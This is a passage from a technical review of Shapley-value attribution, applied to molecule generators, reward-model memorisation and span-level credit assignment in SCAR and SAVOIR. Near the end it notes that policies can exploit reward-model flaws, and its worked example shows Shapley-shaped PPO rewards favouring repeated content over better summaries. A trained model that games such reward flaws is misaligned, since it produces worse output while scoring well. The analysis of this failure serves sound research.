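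A S and colleagues first used saliency, which here scores each atom by its influence on the decision to stop building. It uses integrated gradients, which move the atom's features gradually from a baseline to their actual values and add up the effects. Like Shapley values, these effects should sum to the total change in the model's output. But A S and colleagues scored each atom by summing the absolute values of its features' effects, so the atom scores no longer sum to that change.

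They then made small chemical edits to the parts of the molecule with high scores, such as replacing a methyl group with fluorine. In two examples, the best edits raised QED by 0.015 and 0.051. They didn't compare these with edits to randomly chosen parts, so it isn't clear that saliency found the parts that matter most. They can't repeat the test on the same network because its trained weights no longer exist.

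The rest of the study used saved embeddings of 32,054 molecules, each a list of 256 numbers with which the network represents a molecule. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses each embedding in terms of factors, only some of which are active for any one molecule. In a version with 128 factors, one factor had a correlation of 0.76 with molecular size, and two others had correlations of −0.57 and 0.54 with polarity. A second network, which predicted molecular properties from the factors, explained 92% of the variance in polarity and 71% in size, but only 25% in QED.

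This suggested that the generator represented drug-likeness as a mixture of simpler properties. To test whether it had learned to do so, A S and colleagues ran linear probes, simple models that predict a property from the embedding, on both the trained network and an untrained one with the same architecture. The probe for QED explained 58.6% of the variance with the trained network and 58.1% with the untrained one. Across eleven properties, training improved the probe scores by at most 0.036. A S and colleagues conclude that the apparent organisation comes mostly from the architecture and the atom features it receives.

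A larger autoencoder, with 1,024 factors, found separate factors for fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine. Removing a factor mostly affected one property. In the clearest cases, the effect on that property was roughly 8 to 23 times the average effect on the others. However, when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, only 2.7% of the factors had even a moderately close match. They haven't checked whether the untrained network would produce the same chemical detectors.

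Shapley values could have divided the QED variance that the probe explained among groups of factors, accounting for overlaps between the groups. But the shares would not show what the generator had learned, because the probe explains almost the same amount of variance for the untrained network. A retraining game with the eight QED descriptors as players would be more informative. The value of a coalition could be the average QED of molecules from a generator trained on only the descriptors in that coalition. This would require training 255 generators, and it would miss the separate chlorine and bromine factors because neither element is a player.

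### Composing generators instead of retraining them

No published study appears to have ranked the objectives of a molecule generator by Shapley value. The closest use is in *SEISMO* (Krüger, Hunklinger and colleagues, 2026), where a language model proposes a molecule, receives feedback and tries again. One objective is predicted potency. SHAP values show how each of 167 structural features affected the prediction, and the language model receives the ten highest and ten lowest. The players are therefore features of a molecule, not objectives. *SEISMO* also reports the score for each objective separately. When the reward is a weighted sum, the weighted scores are already the Shapley values, as with the walking robot's return.

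Ranking objectives by their effect on the generator would require a generator for every coalition of objectives. *Routing by Reaching* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get these generators from ones trained on a single objective each. The method combines the single-objective generators' choices at each step of building a molecule, much as the reconstruction for preference datasets combines language models.

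The method relies on the reaching probability uᵢ(s), which is the probability that generator i passes through the partial molecule s. For a weighted sum of rewards, the combined generator takes its next step with probability

$$p_M(s'\mid s)=\frac{\sum_i\omega_iZ_i\,u_i(s)\,p_i(s'\mid s)}{\sum_i\omega_iZ_i\,u_i(s)}$$

where pᵢ(s′ | s) is generator i's probability for that step and Zᵢ is its total reward. The result is the same as picking one generator at random at the start, with probability proportional to ωᵢZᵢ, and letting it build the whole molecule. At each step, the formula gives generator i a weight equal to the probability that it is the one at work, given the partial molecule so far.

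For other combinations, Yoon and colleagues apply the chosen rule to the products uᵢ(s)pᵢ(s′ | s) and rescale the results to add up to 1. This is exact for weighted sums but generally approximate for other rules. The example below has four molecules, two built from a ring and two from a chain. Each objective's rewards add up to 1, so they are also the probabilities with which its single-objective generator produces each molecule.

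| Molecule | Drug-likeness reward | Binding reward | Equal sum, target | Equal sum, composed | Product, target | Product, composed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Ring B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Chain C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Chain D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The product is wrong at the choice between ring and chain because the method multiplies the two generators' total probabilities of choosing a ring, 0.8 and 0.4, regardless of whether both generators assign high probability to the same ring molecules.

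Yoon and colleagues tested the method on a 32 × 32 grid, where they could calculate the correct probabilities. They measured error as the sum of the absolute differences from these probabilities, which can be at most 2. For weighted sums of two to five objectives, the error was 0.003, compared with 0.021 to 0.048 for Jain and colleagues' preference-conditioned network. Averaging the generators without using reaching probabilities gave errors of about 0.1. The main results had errors between 0.07 and 0.23 for two nonlinear rules, one favouring molecules that score well on both objectives and the other favouring those that score well on only the first. The largest distortions were mostly where the target distribution has low probability.

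They also generated molecules with binding, synthesis and QED as the objectives. With the rule that favours high scores on everything, about 65% of the molecules passed all three thresholds, compared with 40% for an earlier method that trains an extra classifier for each combination. The true probabilities aren't known for such a large set of molecules. The weighted sums in these tests also used β = 32, so the proof of exactness doesn't apply to them.

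### Coalition values from composed generators

The exact case, where β is 1, is the least interesting for a Shapley ranking. A generator for a weighted sum is then a mixture of the single-objective generators, so its average on any measure is a weighted average of theirs. Its share of molecules that do well on every objective therefore can't exceed that of the best single-objective generator. The analyst can calculate the value of every non-empty coalition from the single-objective averages, without composing any generators.

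Multiplying two rewards can produce a larger share of passing molecules than using either reward alone. Suppose a molecule passes if both its rewards are at least 0.2, so only ring B passes. Ring B makes up 20% of the molecules from the drug-likeness generator, 30% from the binding generator, 25% from the equal sum and 33% from the product. A product also gives the empty coalition a natural definition. With no factors, every molecule has a reward of 1, so all four are equally likely and 25% pass.

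| Generator for both objectives | Molecules that pass | Shapley value, drug-likeness | Shapley value, binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 25% | −5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Product, exact | 33.3% | −0.8 points | 9.2 points |
| Product, composed | 36.4% | 0.7 points | 10.7 points |

The composed product overstates the pass rate by 3 percentage points, enough to change the sign of drug-likeness's share. The ranking of the shares stays the same because an error in the value of the full coalition, or of the empty one, shifts every share by the same amount.

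With three objectives, errors in the pairs could also change the ranking. An analyst could train the three single-objective generators and the full product generator directly and compose only the three pairs, which takes four training runs instead of seven. Training one of the pairs as well would give a direct check on the composed values. Yoon and colleagues don't include a plain product in their main experiments, so there is little evidence yet about how large its errors would be for real molecules.

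## Text properties and text spans scored by a reward model

A reward model for text usually produces a single number, which may reflect accuracy, length, politeness and many other properties at once. The analyst therefore has no separate reward terms to remove or reweight, unlike with a molecule generator, whose objectives are named. The players in the Shapley calculation must instead be properties that the analyst measures, such as length, or pieces of the response itself.

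### Predicting which preferences a reward model gets right

*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) uses measured properties to study which preferences reward models memorize from two public datasets. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs of responses, generated by 21 models and judged by about 1,400 users. The balanced English part of Community has 137,000 pairs, all generated by one model and judged by about 770 users.

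For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models based on the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Each training run left out some of the users, so every pair was in the training data of 20 reward models and held out from the other five. For each pair, they averaged the probability that the models gave to the user's actual choice, separately for these two groups. If the average is 0.9 for the models trained on the pair and 0.4 for the others, the pair's memorisation is the difference, 0.5.

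Each player is the difference in one property between the preferred and the rejected response in a pair. Automatic tools measured 84 properties of every response, in seven blocks: complexity (including length), emotion, dialogue acts, politeness, sycophancy, human-like self-description, and behaviours such as refusing or adding a disclaimer. Verhoeven and colleagues added information from the datasets, such as which model wrote each response and how strongly the user preferred it.

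A small neural network learned to predict a pair's training score, held-out score or memorisation from these properties, and SHAP attributed each prediction to the properties. A large share for length means length helps predict whether the reward models rank a pair correctly, but it doesn't directly measure how much reward a longer response earns.

The network also only approximates the reward models. On PRISM it explained 56% of the variance in training scores, 52% in held-out scores and 39% in memorisation. On Community the figures were 63%, 38% and 33%. Some of the unexplained variance is probably noise, since each held-out score averages only five reward models.

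Verhoeven and colleagues probably computed marginal Shapley values, although they call them conditional. They set aside 1,000 pairs to fill in the absent properties, which is how SHAP's marginal shortcut works.

### What block sums repair

Many of the properties overlap. For example, the complexity block counts tokens, sentences and distinct words. For held-out pairs in Community, the SHAP scores tended to rise with the number of tokens but fall with the other two counts. If we read these scores separately, we might conclude that length both helps and hurts.

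Verhoeven and colleagues therefore add up the scores within each block F for each pair i:

$$\phi_i^{F}=\sum_{j\in F}\phi_{ij}$$

They then average the absolute value of this sum over all pairs. The table shows the results for the main blocks.

| Block | PRISM, training score | PRISM, held-out score | PRISM, memorisation | Community, memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | not applicable |
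| Strength of the user's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance and similar behaviours | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Emotion | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Dialogue acts | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| User characteristics | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.19 |

Adding the scores within a block removes the arbitrary split between them. With the identical tilt sensors, equivalent controllers had very different marginal attributions, but the two scores always had the same sum. Likewise, the summed score here doesn't depend on whether the network relies on tokens, sentences or any combination of the two.

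The order of the steps greatly affects the totals. If we average the absolute score of each dialogue act in PRISM and then add up the 23 averages, the memorisation total is about 0.5, compared with 0.07 in the table. Dialogue acts would then rank well above complexity, whose total by the same method is about 0.3. Summing first lets opposite scores cancel, which is right if they come from overlapping measurements, but it would also hide real opposite effects from two dialogue acts.

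### Complexity, emotion and the other findings

In PRISM, complexity matters more for held-out pairs than for training pairs. The reward models tended to rank a pair correctly without having seen it when the user preferred the longer or more complex response, but more often needed to have trained on the pair when the user preferred the simpler one. The effect is roughly linear. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models apply a general rule in favour of length and memorise the exceptions. On one measure the effect was reversed, and the reward models did better when the preferred response had a less varied vocabulary. Verhoeven and colleagues suspect that rejected responses containing random text caused this.

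Emotion has a weaker effect with a different shape. A large difference in emotion between the two responses tends to make the user's choice easier to predict, whichever response is more emotional. A single correlation coefficient would mostly miss this pattern because the contributions from positive and negative differences cancel out.

The strength of the user's preference is a better predictor for pairs in the training data than for held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues interpret this as wasted memorisation, since the reward models memorise clear preferences instead of difficult ones. The result for PRISM partly follows from the training loss, which used preference strength. The same pattern appeared for Community, whose loss did not use it.

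A smaller repeat of the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave nearly the same ranking of blocks. Verhoeven and colleagues describe all these results as associations, not causal effects.

### Correlation between blocks

Block sums don't help when the overlap is between blocks, and that overlap seems large here. Verhoeven and colleagues also measured how well each block predicts the scores by itself. For PRISM training scores, the separate shares of variance explained add up to 1.38, although all the blocks together explain only 0.56, so the blocks share much of their predictive information.

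SHAP totals and the variance each block explains by itself can give very different rankings. Complexity has the second-largest SHAP total for held-out pairs in PRISM but explains none of the variance by itself. Dialogue acts explain 24% alone but have a much smaller SHAP total. The paper doesn't explain the zero for complexity. The network may use length mainly to correct its predictions from other blocks, or the separate fit may have failed.

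The identity of the model that wrote a response overlaps with the response's length, since some models write longer answers than others. Suppose three measures of length and one model label all carry exactly the same information. Conditional attribution gives each a quarter of the credit, so the complexity block, which contains the length measures, gets three quarters and model identity gets one quarter. The complexity block gets more only because it has more columns. If the blocks were the players, each would get half. With marginal attribution, the split depends on which columns the network uses, and either block could get all the credit.

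The Owen value, which counts only the orderings that keep each group's members together, would give each block half. An analyst could also treat the blocks as players and refit the three-layer network for every subset. PRISM has 12 blocks, so this would take 4,096 fits, which is feasible for a network that small. Correlated blocks would still share credit, but the number of columns in each block would no longer affect the split.

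### SCAR and the division of a reward among spans

The players can also be parts of a single response. In ordinary training, the reward model scores only the complete response, so the language model isn't told directly which words contributed to the score. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide the score among parts of the response, and gives each part its share as a reward during training.

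A part may be a token, a grammatical phrase or a whole sentence, depending on the length of the response. The coalition value v(S) is the reward model's score for the response with the parts outside S replaced by blanks. Cao and colleagues limit the computation by arranging the parts in a hierarchy and calculating Owen values, so the number of reward-model queries grows quadratically with the number of parts instead of exponentially.

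One example is a film review that calls some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but the story "powerful and moving". The word "moving" gets a share of 4.0 and "powerful" gets 2.2, while most of the words in the complaint get negative shares. An earlier method divides the reward according to the reward model's attention weights, which are never negative, so it can't penalise the complaint.

The reward at token t is

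$$R_t=R_t^{\text{KL}}+\alpha\,\phi_t+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,r(x,y)$$

where R_t^KL is the usual penalty for departing from the reference model, φ_t is the share of the part that ends at token t (zero if none does), T is the last token and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. With α = 0 this is ordinary training, and with α = 1 the shares replace the final score completely.

Cao and colleagues prove that the optimal policy is the same for every α. The shares add up to r(x, y) by the efficiency axiom, so neither the total reward for a complete response nor the ranking of policies depends on α. The proof requires a discount factor of 1, complete responses and shares that add up exactly. It also sets v(∅) to zero, although a reward model may give a blank response some other score. If the software used that score, the shares would add up to r(x, y) minus the score. Subtracting it would be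 harmless only if it were the same for every response to a given prompt, whatever the response's length.

The theorem gives no reason to prefer Shapley values over any other division, because an equal or random split would also add up to r(x, y). The support for Shapley values therefore comes from the experiments, which covered positive film reviews, summaries of Reddit posts and helpful answers to instructions. The table shows the average test reward over five random seeds.

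| Task | Reward at the end only | Equal split over tokens | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

SCAR also beat the attention-based method on all three tasks. These scores come from the same reward models used in training, so they could partly reflect flaws that training exploited. Cao and colleagues therefore had other language models compare the responses. These judges preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary training 61.2% of the time, and its answers to instructions 56.3% of the time. The gains are real but smaller than the jump from 1.60 to 4.35 suggests.

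The extra computation depends on the size of the parts. For summaries, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens as players and 7 with phrases, and both reached a similar reward. The comparison used only one run of each.

### SAVOIR and the value of an utterance

*SAVOIR* applies the same idea to conversations in which an agent tries to reach a goal, such as selling furniture above a certain price. The players are the agent's utterances. To calculate v(S), the method keeps only the utterances in S and the partner's replies to them, continues the conversation twice, and averages the scores. It then uses the shares to train a reward model that scores single utterances.

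The paper tests the two main components separately on SOTOPIA-Hard, a set of 14 difficult social scenarios. In the baseline, a language model assigns credit to each utterance. The score, from 0 to 10, measures how well the agent reached its goal.

| Version | Goal score | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.68 | |
| Continued conversations only | 6.89 | 3.1% |
| Shapley division only | 6.96 | 4.2% |
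| Both | 7.18 | 7.5% |

This is a retraining game with two players. Continuing the conversations adds 0.21 without Shapley division and 0.22 with it, so its Shapley value is 0.215. Shapley division adds 0.28 without continuation and 0.29 with it, so its Shapley value is 0.285. The two ingredients hardly interact. Their ranking is less certain, because their separate scores, 6.89 for continuation and 6.96 for Shapley division, are close and the paper reports no variation between training runs.

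It is also unclear how the version with Shapley division alone worked. According to *SAVOIR*, it used the outcome of the full conversation as v(S). If every non-empty coalition has that same value, the first utterance to join gets all the credit, and averaging over orders gives every utterance an equal share. The actual experiment must have differed from this description, so the 4.2% gain can't be confidently attributed to Shapley's rule.

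The method then rescales the shares, which removes the efficiency property. In a worked example, four utterances have shares of 0.4, 0.8, 1.5 and 0.3, which add up to the total gain of 3. After rescaling, they are 0.83, 4.17, 10 and 0. The best utterance in any conversation gets 10 and the worst gets 0, however well the conversation went. SCAR's theorem would not apply to a reward rescaled this way.

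There is some evidence that the scores make sense to people. Five annotators compared how the two reward models assigned credit and found SAVOIR's assignment fairer in 67.1% of cases and the baseline's fairer in 15.7%.

### When one span depends on another

Words depend on each other more tightly than most of the players in earlier examples. Suppose a reward model for positive sentiment gives "not bad" a score of 1, "bad" a score of −2 and "not" a score of 0. The Shapley values are then

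$$\phi_{\text{not}}=\tfrac12(0+3)=1.5,\qquad \phi_{\text{bad}}=\tfrac12(-2+1)=-0.5$$

The word "bad" gets a penalty even though it is part of a compliment. Treating the whole phrase as one player avoids this, which is a good reason to split text at grammatical boundaries, as SCAR does for medium-length responses. But the same problem can arise between sentences, as when one raises an objection and the next answers it.

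Blanking out words can also leave text that nobody would write. A reward model learns from complete responses, so its scores for fragments may be arbitrary. Cao and colleagues list this as a limitation, and don't report how closely their reward models' scores for fragments match human judgements. They add that the method may not suit rule-based rewards that check only a final answer. With such a reward, a coalition would score 1 if it contained the answer and 0 otherwise, so all the reasoning steps would be null players and SCAR would assign the whole reward to the answer.

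Cao and colleagues say that v(S) would ideally be the expected reward when the language model fills the gaps. This resembles conditional attribution. It would avoid strange fragments, but the language model could often restore the missing text. If a response reads "The capital of France is Paris", removing "Paris" would barely lower the expected reward, because the language model would write it again. The shares would also change during training as the language model got better at filling gaps.

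SAVOIR has a milder version of both problems. If the agent's offer is missing, its later "Great, let's get started" makes little sense. The agent can also make the offer again when the conversation continues, which reduces the credit for the original offer.

### Errors in an explanation and in a reward

A wrong share in an explanation does not change the reward model. Someone who reads that "bad" lowered a score can check by editing the sentence, and the mistake does no harm unless they act on it. When the same share is used in training, it influences every update, and the language model's writing gradually changes in ways that increase the share.

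In SCAR, errors that only move credit between the spans of one response don't change its total reward, so they don't change the optimal policy, though they may slow learning. An error in the total is more serious because it changes which responses are best. SAVOIR can make this kind of error because it rescales the shares and then trains a network to predict them, without requiring the predictions to add up to the outcome.

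Even correct Shapley values can be misleading rewards. The following illustration doesn't come from either paper. Suppose a summary's first sentence states a key fact worth 3. The second sentence can either add a new detail worth 1 or repeat the fact, which would be worth 3 on its own but adds nothing after the first sentence.

| Second sentence | Total reward | Share of first sentence | Share of second sentence |
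|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the fact | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Adds a new detail | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The new detail gives the better summary, but Cao and colleagues train with PPO, which updates each choice according to the rewards that come after it. For the second sentence, the repetition earns 1.5 and the new detail earns 1, so PPO favours the repetition. The repetition also takes 1.5 away from the first sentence, but PPO doesn't count that loss because the first sentence is already written. If the model also gets part of the final score, the repetition still earns more whenever α is above 2/3, and Cao and colleagues used 0.8 or 1.

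This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the better summary still has the higher total. Cao and colleagues connect their proof to potential-based shaping, but in that method the reward for a step depends only on the text as it stands just before and just after that step, while a Shapley share also depends on what the model writes later. SCAR's higher rewards suggest that the effect wasn't severe in the three tasks, though nobody seems to have measured it.

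Alternatively, each sentence can be credited with the rise in the reward model's score when it is added to the text so far. The first sentence then gets 3, and the second gets 0 if it repeats the fact or 1 if it adds the new detail. This method uses a single order, as asymmetric Shapley values do when only one order is allowed, and it is a true case of potential-based shaping. It also needs only one query per sentence, and it scores the beginnings of responses, which are closer to normal text than responses full of gaps.
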